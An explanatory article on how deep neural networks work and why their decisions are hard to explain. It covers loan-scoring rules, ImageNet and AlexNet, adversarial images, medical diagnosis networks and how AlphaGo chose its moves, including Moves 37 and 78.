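# Deep learning's landmark results and the problem of explaining its decisions in high-stakes use

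## What makes a deep network a black box, and why does it matter?

In deep learning, a programmer fixes only the general structure of a program, which is many layers of simple calculations. An automatic procedure then sets the numbers used in those calculations by working through examples. The finished program is called a deep neural network. Between 2012 and 2016, these networks began to outperform other methods in several fields where researchers had struggled for decades. In 2012, one almost halved the error rate in the ImageNet contest, where programs sort photographs into a thousand categories, as Bengio, LeCun and Hinton recall in *Deep Learning for AI*. In 2016, AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go. Google began to move its translation service to neural networks the same year.

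The people who build a deep neural network can see its inputs, its outputs and every number in between, yet may still be unable to explain in ordinary terms why it gave one answer and not another. Engineers call such a system a black box. This does little harm in a board game, but it is more troubling in a high-stakes decision, meaning one that can seriously affect someone's health, liberty, money or legal position, such as a diagnosis, a bail ruling or a loan. Many researchers and lawmakers concluded that deep networks are hard to oversee in such settings and hard to reconcile with the law. Judging that conclusion requires understanding how a network works and what exactly is opaque about it.

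### Weighted sums, layers and small corrections

A network takes in a list of numbers, for instance the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or the entries on a loan form. Its basic working part is the unit, or neuron. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and puts the total *z* through a simple nonlinear function. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review of the field for the journal *Nature*, give the most popular function as f(*z*) = max(*z*, 0), which leaves a positive total alone and replaces a negative one with zero. Take a unit with inputs 0.5 and 0.2 and weights 2 and −3. The total is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the unit outputs 0.4. With a second weight of −6 the total would be −0.2 and the output 0. (Real units usually add a constant as well.)

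Units that process the same inputs in parallel form a layer. Their outputs become the inputs of the next layer, and the last layer produces the answer, such as a score for each category of object.

A deep network depends on its nonlinear function because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. Without the function, a hundred layers could compute nothing that one layer could not. A single weighted sum with a cut-off can only divide the possible inputs in two along a flat boundary. LeCun and colleagues illustrate this limit with the example of the Samoyed, a white dog that looks like a wolf. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses may have very different pixels, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose may have very similar ones. No flat boundary through the pixel values will separate both Samoyeds from the wolf. A stack of perhaps 5 to 20 nonlinear layers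 can, because each layer re-describes the image in terms that depend less on pose and lighting and more on the differences between the animals.

Nobody chooses the weights. They start at more or less random values, and training adjusts them. The training procedure shows the network an example with a known answer, measures the error, and works out for each weight whether a tiny increase would make the error larger or smaller. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. In symbols,

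*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*E*/∂*w*,

where *E* is the error, ∂*E*/∂*w* is the rate at which the error changes with the weight *w*, and *η* is a small step size.

Suppose the unit above should have produced 1 instead of 0.4, and that the error is half the squared difference, 0.18. The error's rates of change are −0.3 for the first weight and −0.12 for the second. With a step size of 0.1, the weights move from 2 and −3 to 2.03 and −2.988, the output rises to about 0.417, and the error falls to about 0.17. In a network with many layers, backpropagation does the same calculation backwards from the output, using the chain rule of calculus to pass the rates of change from each layer to the one below. Engineers repeat the correction over small batches of examples until the average error stops falling, then measure the network's accuracy on a test set of examples not used in training.

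In 2015, LeCun and colleagues wrote that a typical deep-learning system could have up to hundreds of millions of weights, which they compared to knobs. Training sets each weight through a very long series of tiny adjustments, all made to reduce error and not to make the result readable.

### Why visible weights do not give reasons

A model that people can read makes a useful contrast. Hind, Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions*, used data on about 10,000 people who had applied for credit secured on their homes, with a record of whether each later fell 90 days or more behind on repayment. From these data an algorithm produced a rule for approving applications. With the thresholds rounded by hand, it fits on three lines:

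- Approve if card and similar debt is at most 60% of the credit limit, more than 85% of the applicant's credit agreements have never been in arrears, the accounts are on average more than four years old, and the last 12 months show no arrears.
- Approve also if that debt is at most 40% of the limit and nobody has made a credit inquiry about the applicant in the last two years.
- Otherwise refuse.

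Anyone can apply this rule and see why it gives a particular answer. An applicant whose debt is 70% of the limit fails both tests for that reason alone. Another applicant, with debt at 50% and a clean record, fails only because the accounts average three years, and can work out that waiting would help. A loan officer who thinks four years is too strict knows which number to dispute. Machine learning produced this rule from data, just as it produces a network's weights, so learning from data does not by itself make a model opaque.

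The rule correctly predicted repayment for 71% of applicants. In *AI Explainability 360*, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2021) describe another rule set from the same data, with two rules of three conditions each, that reached 72%, compared with about 74% for the best model of any type. This rule set won a competition in which data scientists had to predict a model's output quickly and correctly from explanations of the model. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) points out that such short rules answer only yes or no, so a lender cannot use them to rank applicants well from safest to riskiest.

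A modest neural network for the same job might have 20 entries from the form as inputs and three hidden layers of 1,000 units each, which gives it about two million weights. The debt figure can affect the score through a billion routes, one for every way of picking a unit from each hidden layer. The effect of a small change in debt is found by multiplying the weights along each route and adding up the products, leaving out any route that includes a unit whose output is zero. Which units output zero depends on all 20 entries, so a little more debt may lower the score for one applicant and raise it for the next. No weight in the network corresponds to "debt above 60%".

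Bengio and colleagues describe the same feature as a strength. Older artificial intelligence stored knowledge in symbols and hand-written rules. A neural network represents a concept as a pattern of activity across many units, and relations between concepts as tables of weights. If the patterns for Tuesday and Thursday are similar, whatever the network has learned about one day carries over to the other without a hand-written rule. Spreading knowledge out in this way lets the network generalise, but it also means that nobody can point to where a particular piece of knowledge is stored.

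Networks have grown much larger since, and the description still holds. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes billions of weights forming "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher", in which each neuron connects to thousands of others and most neurons seem to perform several unrelated functions. The researchers trained small language models with nearly all weights forced to zero and could then trace how a model carried out some simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right type of mark. However, setting more weights to zero made a model of a given size less capable.

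How easily a person can follow a model depends as much on its size as on its type. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) proposes a strict test of transparency, which is whether a person could take the input and the model's numbers and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. For the loan rule, that takes under a minute. For the two-million-weight network, a clerk doing one multiplication a second without sleeping would need about 23 days, and would then have a score but no reason for it. But Lipton also notes that a rule list with thousands of entries, or a weighted sum over a huge number of inputs, may fail the test more badly than a compact network. The inputs must also be meaningful to a person. Hind and colleagues removed a ready-made outside risk score from their data because it made the explanations more opaque.

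### Secrecy, expertise and complexity

People call algorithms opaque for very different reasons, one of which is secrecy. COMPAS, a commercial tool that many American courts consult on bail and parole, uses more than 130 factors to estimate the chance that someone will be arrested again. Its owner does not publish the formula. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) counts both proprietary models like this and models too complicated for any human to comprehend as black boxes. A legislature or a court could end the secrecy by ordering the owner to publish the formula.

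Sometimes people can't understand a model because they lack training. According to Lipton, FICO, the company behind the main American credit score, builds its credit models with logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason. Logistic regression converts a weighted sum into a probability. Few borrowers could read such a model, but a statistician could read it and explain it to them.

Complexity is a separate obstacle from secrecy and lack of technical knowledge. The engineers who trained a deep neural network have the weights, the code and the expertise, but even they cannot read off the reasons for its decisions. A bank's network may be secret, technical and complex all at once, which is one reason people confuse the three and one reason a law that forces disclosure can leave complexity, the deepest problem, unsolved. The discussion below concerns complexity.

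There are broadly two ways to respond to a deep network's opacity. One is to use an interpretable model instead, which is simple enough for a person to follow how it gets from input to output. Rudin stresses that the right form varies with the field. It may be a short list of rules, or a model guaranteed never to lower its risk estimate as debt rises. The other is to keep the black box and add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model gives its output. Lipton sums up the difference in two questions, "how does the model work?" and "what else can the model tell me?"

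A post-hoc explanation comes from outside the model's own calculation, so it can be wrong about that calculation. Researchers call an explanation faithful to the degree that it matches what the model actually computed. Rudin argues that perfect faithfulness is impossible, since an explanation that matched the black box everywhere would be equivalent to it and would make it redundant. That seems too strong, because "Debt was above 60%" leaves out most of the loan rule and is still a true and sufficient reason for a refusal. In practice, though, nobody can check such a short statement against a network's long calculation by eye. Lipton adds that people are in much the same position, since doctors and judges explain their decisions after the fact and nobody can inspect their brains to see whether the explanations are right.

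### The argument of 2017

Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, begin with deep learning's successes in images, language and games. They attribute the networks' opacity to their "nested non-linear structure", the layers of weighted sums and kinks described above. Their example is move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which experts did not expect and could not explain at the time. They concede that this did not matter in Go, but argue that in medicine it would be irresponsible to trust a black box by default, and that a human expert should be able to check every far-reaching decision.

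The paper gives four reasons for wanting explanations. Verification bears most directly on safety, because an expert who sees what a model relies on can notice that it is absurd, as with a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. Explanations also help engineers improve a system, by making its weaknesses easier to find and by showing when two equally accurate models rely on different features of the data. People may learn from the system, as Go players did from AlphaGo, and as scientists hope to when they care more about the law behind a pattern than about the prediction. The fourth reason is compliance with legislation. Someone must answer for a wrong decision, and a person whose loan application is rejected by a bank's software may want to know why. The paper interpreted new European Union rules as creating a "right to explanation".

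Not all of these reasons apply to every use, and two of the three researchers later distinguished more sharply between uses. In *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Samek and Müller (2019) say that explanations are not a key requirement for consumer electronics or online translation, where the consequences of a failure are "rather unspectacular". They say opacity may disqualify a system altogether where a single error can cause a death or a large financial loss.

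Put in order, and with the steps made explicit, the argument runs like this:

1. Deep neural networks are highly accurate, so hospitals, banks and public bodies will want to use them for high-stakes decisions.
2. Nobody can state a network's reasons for a particular output in terms that a person understands.
3. High accuracy on a test set does not show that the reasons are sound.
4. An overseer who cannot see the reasons cannot catch the errors.
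5. The law demands reasons for decisions of this kind.

The conclusion is that no one should rely on a deep network for such decisions unless its reasons can somehow be brought into view.

The steps in this argument need very different kinds of evidence. Whether anyone can state a network's reasons depends on the tools available at the time, and Samek and colleagues were building tools to make this possible. A network can be accurate without having sound reasons because engineers usually draw the test set from the same pool as the training examples, so a network that relies on a misleading pattern found throughout the pool can still score well. Researchers would have to examine actual networks to learn how often this happens and whether testing on data from elsewhere would expose it. The claim about overseers concerns how people behave, and the 2017 paper reports no experiment on it. It is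 not obviously true, since a doctor may catch a wrong diagnosis by examining the patient and may overlook one that comes with a persuasive explanation. On the law, Samek and Müller were more careful in 2019, when they wrote that it was not yet clear how the European requirements would work in practice.

Someone who accepts all five steps still has to choose a remedy. Samek and colleagues wanted better methods for explaining the networks people already use. Rudin wants people to stop using black boxes for high-stakes decisions and build interpretable models instead.

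## How did a network learn to recognise the objects in ImageNet?

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, arranged by the nouns in WordNet, an electronic dictionary that groups English words by meaning. By August 2014 it held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers' account of the contest. To fill a category, the organisers searched for the noun and its synonyms on image search engines in several languages. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to confirm that each picture matched its category. A few workers' votes were enough to confirm a picture of a "cat", but a "Burmese cat" needed more.

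The yearly ImageNet contest began in 2010 and used 1,000 of the dataset's categories. By 2012, 120 of these were breeds of dog. Entrants that year had 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images for checking their progress. The organisers scored the programs on another 100,000 images, whose labels they kept secret.

Each photograph had one official label, although many showed several objects. The organisers therefore let a program name five categories for each image and counted an error only if none of them matched the official label. The share of images with such an error is the top-5 error, which would be 99.5% for random guessing. Top-1 error is stricter because it counts only the program's best guess. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out that the top-5 rule also allows up to four wrong guesses on a photograph with a single object.

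### From pixels to probabilities

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto built the 2012 winner, now known as AlexNet after Krizhevsky. They describe it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. The network takes in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, green and blue value, and passes these 150,528 numbers through eight layers of weights.

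AlexNet's first five layers are convolutional, which means they apply small filters at many positions. Each filter in the first layer covers a patch of 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, so it has 363 weights, whereas a unit connected to the whole image would need 150,528. The network computes the filter's weighted sum at one patch, moves four pixels along and computes it again with the same weights, until it has covered the image in about 3,000 positions. The results form a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. Because the weights are the same everywhere, a filter that learns to detect an edge in one corner can also detect it in another, which a unit connected to the whole image could not do.

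A filter with two weights, −1 and 1, shows how this picks out an edge. Sliding it along a row of pixels with brightness 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 gives totals of 0, 0.8 and 0, so the filter responds only where dark meets light. On a row that runs from light to dark, the middle total is −0.8, which the rectifier, the max(*z*, 0) function described earlier, turns into 0. Krizhevsky and colleagues chose the rectifier for speed. Older networks used S-shaped functions that flatten out for large totals, so small changes in the weights hardly affect the error and training is slow. On a smaller image task, a network with rectifiers reached the same training error six times faster.

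Pooling follows the first, second and fifth layers and keeps only the largest value in each 3-by-3 block of a filter's map. This shrinks the map, and the result often stays the same when the object shifts slightly. The later convolutional layers apply their filters to the maps from the layer below, so they can respond to combinations of edges, and then to combinations of those combinations.

The last three layers are fully connected, meaning that every unit receives every output of the layer below. Two of them have 4,096 units each. The first alone has about 38 million of the network's 60 million weights. The final layer has 1,000 units, one per category, and a function called softmax converts their totals into probabilities:

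*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

With only three categories and totals of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%.

A network with 60 million weights can memorise 1.2 million images. Krizhevsky and colleagues made this harder by training on randomly placed crops of each photograph, mirror images and slightly altered colours. They also used dropout, which sets each unit in the first two fully connected layers to zero with a probability of one half each time the network processes a training image. This prevents a unit from depending on the presence of another particular unit. When the trained network classifies images, all the units are active and their outputs are halved. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards, which are chips that were designed for video games and do many multiplications at once. Neither card had enough memory for the whole network, so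 each held half of the filters, and the cards exchanged results only at certain layers.

The team's best entry had a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, which combined several classifiers built on hand-designed image features. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which were first trained on the full ImageNet collection of 15 million images. Five networks trained only on the contest's images reached 16.4%, the figure many histories give, and a single network reached 18.2%, still eight percentage points better than the runner-up.

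### What people could read in the filters

First-layer filters work directly on pixels, so each one can be shown as a small coloured tile. The 96 tiles show stripes at various angles and spacings, along with blobs of colour. In every training run, the filters on one graphics card came out mostly colourless and those on the other mostly coloured. These filters are easy to understand, but they hold only 34,848 weights, or about 0.06% of the network's total. A filter in a higher layer works on the maps from other filters, so its weights do not form a picture.

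In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) complained that without an understanding of why such networks worked, improving them came down to trial and error. To see what the deeper layers responded to, they ran the network on a photograph, picked one strong response in a chosen layer and set the rest of that layer to zero. They then worked back towards the pixels by applying the filters in reverse. Pooling keeps the largest value in each region but discards its position, so they recorded these positions when they ran the network and used them when working backwards. This produced an image of the parts of the photograph that had caused the response. They repeated the process for the nine photographs in the validation set that activated each filter most strongly.

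In the second layer, filters responded to corners and to edges between colours. Third-layer filters picked out printed text and textures such as mesh. The fourth layer had filters for dogs' faces and birds' legs, and the fifth had filters for whole objects, such as keyboards, in different positions. The reconstructions showed that one fifth-layer filter was responding to the grass in the background of photographs that otherwise seemed to have nothing in common.

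These pictures also revealed faults in AlexNet. Its first layer had filters for very fine and very coarse patterns but few for anything in between. The second layer's images contained false patterns, caused by moving the first filters four pixels at a time. Zeiler and Fergus reduced the first filters to 7 by 7 pixels and moved them two pixels at a time. Averaging five networks of this design gave an error of 15.3%, against 16.4% for five AlexNets trained on the same images. A larger combination reached 14.8%, then the best published result. This is an early case of researchers using interpretability to make a network more accurate. But the faults were in the two lowest layers, where a person can recognise a bad filter on sight, and Zeiler and Fergus might have found the same design by trying a range of filter sizes.

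Zeiler and Fergus also tested what the answer depended on, by sliding a grey square over a photograph and watching the probabilities change. Covering a Pomeranian's face sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian", and the network's top answer became "tennis ball", because the dog had one. In a photograph of a car, the strongest fifth-layer response was to lettering on the bodywork, yet covering a wheel affected the answer more. A picture of what excites one filter therefore does not show why the network gave its answer. (The grey square is a forerunner of the heatmaps that later methods produce.)

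Zeiler and Fergus also tested which parts of the network mattered by removing whole layers from their copy of AlexNet and retraining the rest. The full copy had an error of 18.1%. Without the two large fully connected layers, which held most of the weights, the error rose only to 22.4%. Without two of the middle convolutional layers it was 22.1%, and without all four layers it was 50.1%. They concluded that depth matters more than any single part. This is useful to engineers but does not explain why the network gives a particular answer.

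Later work cast doubt on how much the pictures revealed. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) applied the reverse method to a network without pooling and got no sharp, recognisable images from the higher layers. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) objected that interpreting such images is subjective and usually done by the method's inventors. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Szegedy, Zaremba, Sutskever, Fergus and colleagues, had already raised a more basic problem. The team collected the photographs that most activated a single unit, then those that most activated a random combination of units. The second set looked just as coherent as the first, so finding a theme in the images that most activate a unit does not show that the network uses that unit to represent the theme.

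### Residual networks and the human score

In 2014, Google's GoogLeNet lowered the winning error to 6.7%. By then, adding layers had stopped helping. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), from Microsoft, reports a top-5 error of 16.6% for a 30-layer network and 13.3% for a 14-layer one. Networks that were too deep also did worse on their training images, so memorisation was not the cause. In principle this should not happen, since the extra layers could pass their input along unchanged, but training failed to find weights that did so.

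Later that year the same group solved the problem with the residual network, or ResNet, described in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). A shortcut carries the input *x* around a few layers and adds it to their output *F*(*x*), giving *x* + *F*(*x*). To pass the input on unchanged, the layers now only need to output zero. Otherwise they learn a correction to it. The shortcut adds no weights. A combination of residual networks, some of them 152 layers deep, won the 2015 contest with an error of 3.57%.

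That was below the 5.1% quoted as the human error rate, a figure that came from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues had two annotators label test images using a screen that listed all 1,000 categories, with 13 example photographs for each. The first practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 with an error rate of 5.1%, compared with GoogLeNet's 6.8% on the same images. The second practised on only 100 images, then labelled 258 with an error rate of 12.0%. Andrej Karpathy, one of the paper's co-authors, writes that people jokingly call him the "reference human for ImageNet".

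The first annotator and GoogLeNet tended to make different mistakes. Of the annotator's errors, 37% were confusions between similar breeds or species, which GoogLeNet seldom made, and 24% came from not realising that a category was on the list. About a fifth of GoogLeNet's errors involved small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem, which the annotator never missed, and another 13% involved photographs with colour filters. When the organisers counted an image as correct if either annotator got it right, the human error rate on the 204 images that both had labelled fell to 2.4%, against 4.9% for GoogLeNet.

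*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* was the first publication to report an error rate below the human figure of 5.1%, with 4.94% in February 2015. On 1,500 images, that difference is about two photographs, and a different random sample could easily have moved the human score by half a percentage point. ResNet's lead was too large to attribute to chance in the same way, but it was still a lead over one man at recalling 1,000 labels. The Microsoft team warned that its 4.94% result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general, and that machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects that people recognised easily.

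### Why the benchmark wore out

According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning error had fallen to 2.25% by 2017, when the organisers retired the classification contest. Researchers kept using the images, usually with the stricter top-1 measure. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues say in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) that this measure is still the most commonly reported score in visual recognition.

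Many of ImageNet's labels are wrong. The organisers checked 1,500 test images in 2014 and found five errors. Volkov and colleagues later asked trained annotators to recheck all 50,000 validation images, and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. A third of the images showed objects from several of the 1,000 categories, and 3.8% showed objects from none of them. Some mistakes are hard to spot. One snake labelled as a Saharan horned viper was a sidewinder, a similar-looking American species, which the annotators discovered only by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

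With this many labelling errors, a higher score may not mean better recognition. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) rescored several models on 625 of the categories. EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet's labels, got 90.1% of its first guesses right by the original labels and 90.0% by the corrected ones. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, rose from 76.4% to 82.4%. On images of a single category where the original label was wrong, GPT-4o was right 38% of the time and EVA-02 27%. This is probably because the training and test images were labelled with the same habits, which a network learns when it is trained on those labels.

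Most of the images that remain difficult are flawed test items. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) ran 66 classifiers on the validation set and found 1,892 images that all of them got wrong. Of those with a clear verdict from the new annotators, 61% had a wrong label. Only 11% were what hard test images should be, correctly labelled photographs of a single object.

### Changes that no person would notice

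An ordinary test set contains only photographs that someone happened to take. Szegedy and colleagues instead looked for images that would make a network fail. Backpropagation can calculate how each pixel affects the error, just as it does for each weight. Starting from a photograph that AlexNet classified correctly, they searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a chosen wrong answer. The altered pictures looked the same as the originals to a person, but AlexNet classified an altered photograph of a school bus as an ostrich. Many of these adversarial examples also fooled networks with different layers or different training photographs.

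Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered a simple explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* of why tiny changes to an image can change a network's answer. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of all the pixel values, and someone shifts each value by a tiny amount *ε*, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Each shift raises the total, by *ε* · Σ|*w*ᵢ| altogether. With AlexNet's 150,528 inputs, an average weight of size 0.01 and an *ε* of 0.007, the total rises by about 10.5, although no single value has visibly changed. In their best-known example, a shift of this size changed GoogLeNet's answer for a photograph from "panda", with 57.7% confidence, to "gibbon", with 99.3%.

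Such images rarely arise by accident, so they matter most where someone has a motive to deceive. They are also evidence that networks and people use different information. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) altered photographs so that a network misclassified them, for example a dog as a cat, and then labelled each photograph with the network's wrong answer. A new network trained only on these photographs did far better than chance on ordinary ones. The faint patterns that people cannot see must therefore carry information about what is in a picture. An explanation that shows only what a person can recognise may omit these patterns.

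### From photographs to patients

Hospitals rarely have a million labelled images, but they can start with a network already trained on ImageNet. Zeiler and Fergus kept the first seven layers of their ImageNet-trained network fixed and retrained only the last on Caltech-256, a different photograph collection, with 60 images per category. The network classified 74.2% of images correctly, compared with 38.8% when they trained it from scratch on the Caltech-256 images.

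In 2016, Gulshan, Peng and colleagues at Google applied the idea to diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* describes how they took a network with ImageNet weights and trained it further on 128,175 retinal photographs, each graded by three to seven eye doctors. They then tested it on 9,963 photographs from an American screening programme and 1,748 from French hospitals, comparing its answers with the majority decision of at least seven ophthalmologists. At one setting, the network caught 90.3% of the cases that needed referral in the American set and 87.0% in the French set, and correctly cleared about 98% of the rest in both. A more cautious setting caught 97.5% and 96.1%, but also raised more false alarms.

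Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues did similar work on skin cancer in *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks* (2017), using 129,450 images covering 2,032 diseases. Their network sorted images into benign growths, malignant growths and skin conditions that are not growths, such as inflammation. It was right 72.1% of the time, compared with about 66% for two dermatologists. On images of lesions that a biopsy had already diagnosed, the network told cancers from harmless growths about as well as 21 dermatologists did. The doctors had only a photograph, without the patient's history or a chance to examine the skin.

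Medical use followed quickly, and in April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic retinopathy and recommends referral without a doctor reading the image. Pretraining on ImageNet was less useful for medical images than it had seemed. Raghu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found in *Transfusion* that it improved accuracy very little on retinal photographs and chest X-rays, and that much smaller networks did about as well as the standard ones.

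None of these accuracy figures showed which features of an image a diagnosis was based on. Gulshan and colleagues acknowledged that their network might be using features that doctors did not know about or had ignored. Such features could be a medical discovery or an accident of the data. YerevaNN (2015), a machine-learning laboratory in Armenia that had worked on retinal images, had already described the second possibility. If different cameras took the pictures, and one grade of disease happened to be more common among the dark ones, a network might learn to predict that grade from darkness. The team knew of no way to detect this from the filters' responses. They suggested testing the network on a separate part of the data, but that exposes the problem only if darkness and disease are not linked there.

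## How did AlphaGo choose its moves, and can anyone explain them?

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 by 19 grid. A player captures stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) estimate in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* that a player has about 250 legal moves per turn and that a game lasts about 150 turns, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. Go therefore has roughly 250¹⁵⁰, or 10³⁶⁰, possible sequences of moves. Chess programs avoid searching every sequence by looking only some way ahead and scoring the positions they reach with a formula. This worked badly in Go, where it is much harder to tell from a position who is winning.

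AlphaGo used one neural network to pick moves worth considering and another to estimate who was ahead. A search procedure combined their outputs.

### Two networks and a search

The policy network gives every legal move a probability. It works much like AlexNet, with filters that slide across the board as if it were an image. Each point on the board has 48 values, rather than a pixel's three colour values, and these record facts such as the colour of the stone there and how many empty points its group touches. Silver and colleagues trained the network to predict the next move in about 30 million positions from games between strong human players on an internet server. The most accurate version was right 57.0% of the time on positions it had not seen, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier program.

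That version averaged the network's answers over eight rotations and reflections of the board, which took 55 milliseconds. AlphaGo played its matches with a smaller network that was right 55.4% of the time and took 5 milliseconds. Speed mattered more than accuracy, as AlphaGo won only 5% of its games against the match version when it used the slower network.

Next, a copy of the policy network played 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself. After each game, training changed the weights *ρ* in proportion to

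*z* · ∂log *p*(*a*|*s*)/∂*ρ*,

where *p*(*a*|*s*) is the probability the network gave to the move *a* that it played in position *s*, and *z* is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Every move in a won game therefore became a little more probable, including the bad ones, and every move in a lost game a little less. Over many games the good moves gain, because they occur more often in wins. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. The only feedback in this process is who won, so at no point does anyone tell the network why a move was good.

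The value network takes a position and returns a number between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). A value of 0.4 corresponds to a 70% chance of winning. When the team trained this network on complete human games, it memorised them, because successive positions differ by one stone but share a result. The team then generated 30 million new games by self-play and used only one position from each, which almost closed the gap between the network's error on its training positions and its error on new ones.

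During a game, AlphaGo explores possible continuations in thousands of simulations. At each turn of a simulation it follows the move with the highest total of

*Q* + *u*, where *u* is proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*).

*Q* is the average result of the simulations that have tried the move, *P* is the policy network's probability for the move, and *N* is the number of those simulations. The bonus *u* first directs the search to moves the policy network rates as likely, then shrinks as the search returns to them. For *P*, the original network trained on human moves worked better than the stronger self-play copy. Silver and colleagues suppose this is because people consider a wider range of promising moves.

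Suppose a position has a popular move with a probability of 0.4 and an odd one with a probability of 0.0001, and that both have the same *Q*. Each move's bonus is 5 · *P* · √*T*/(1 + *N*), where *P* is the move's probability, *N* is its number of visits, and *T* is the number of simulations that have passed through the position. The popular move's bonus falls to that of the unvisited odd move only after 3,999 visits, when 0.4/(1 + *N*) = 0.0001. A change in *Q* can bring the odd move into play much sooner. If the popular move has had 1,000 visits and the odd one none, their bonuses are about 0.063 and 0.016. The search will then try the odd move if the popular move's *Q* drops by 0.05, or 2.5 percentage points of winning chance, while the odd move's *Q* stays the same.

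When a simulation reaches the edge of the part of the tree already explored, AlphaGo scores the position in two ways. The value network gives its estimate *v*. A much cruder program, which predicts only 24.2% of expert moves but needs just two millionths of a second for each, also plays the game out to the end, with a result *z* of 1 or −1. The score is

*V* = (1 − *λ*)*v* + *λz*,

with *λ* set to 0.5. If *v* is 0.4 and the quick game ends in a loss, *V* is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. The program then includes *V* in the average *Q* of every move that led to the position. When time runs out, it plays the move with the most visits. The move with the highest *Q* would be a riskier choice, since a high average may rest on a few lucky results.

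Running on a single machine with five seconds per move, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015, a version running on many machines beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none, although he won two of five faster informal games. No program had previously beaten a professional without a head start. AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions in that match than IBM's Deep Blue had in its chess match against Garry Kasparov. It relied more on its neural networks' evaluations and less on a search that a person could retrace.

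### Move 37 and Move 78

In March 2016 an improved AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, and won four of them. On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone to press on it from above. Players learn to use this move on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo used it on the fifth. David Silver, who led the research, recalls in Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), *AI Finds A Way*, that some players thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. Marc Lanctot, another developer, was watching with colleagues in London. He says many of them could not explain the move and they spent the next hour or two discussing what the plan might be. According to Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly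 where AlphaGo needed it to win.

After the match, Google put the chance of a human playing Move 37 at one in 10,000. The figure presumably comes from a network trained on human games, like the one that supplied *P*. Such an unlikely move gets few simulations at first, and it can become the most visited move only if its results in those simulations are clearly better than those of the alternatives. This explains how AlphaGo came to play the move, but it would not help a Go player understand the move's purpose.

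In the fourth game, Lee played move 78, which Google rated at one in 10,000. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, the move later became known as "God's Touch". NPR's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said AlphaGo made a mistake on move 79, when the value network still estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, and that the estimate collapsed only at move 87. AlphaGo eventually resigned.

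The search also uses *P* to predict the opponent's replies, so it would have explored a reply with a probability of one in 10,000 very little in advance. This may explain why AlphaGo was unprepared for Move 78, but not why the estimate stayed near 70% once the stone was on the board. *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that Redmond, a professional player, went through the game again and became convinced that the move did not work. Yet it had led AlphaGo into a fatal mistake. Senior members of the DeepMind team were still trying to understand the mistake the next morning, when they discussed the key points with Redmond. Aja Huang, one of the developers, said they had corrected the weakness by June.

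### Which parts of a decision people could read

Much of how AlphaGo chose a move could be inspected. Silver and colleagues published the figures behind one move from an informal game against Fan Hui. For each candidate move, they give the policy network's probability, the value network's estimate, the average result from the value network, the average result from the quick games, and the share of simulations that tried the move. They also show the sequence of moves AlphaGo expected next. Fan Hui replied with a different move, but when he discussed the game afterwards, he said he preferred the reply AlphaGo had expected.

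Such figures helped people study the games with Lee. A commentary on the fifth game in DeepMind's *Challenge Match* gives AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning as 56% after move 26, and shows the continuations the program predicted if either side had played a different move. A strong player can follow these continuations on a board and often see what is good about the final position.

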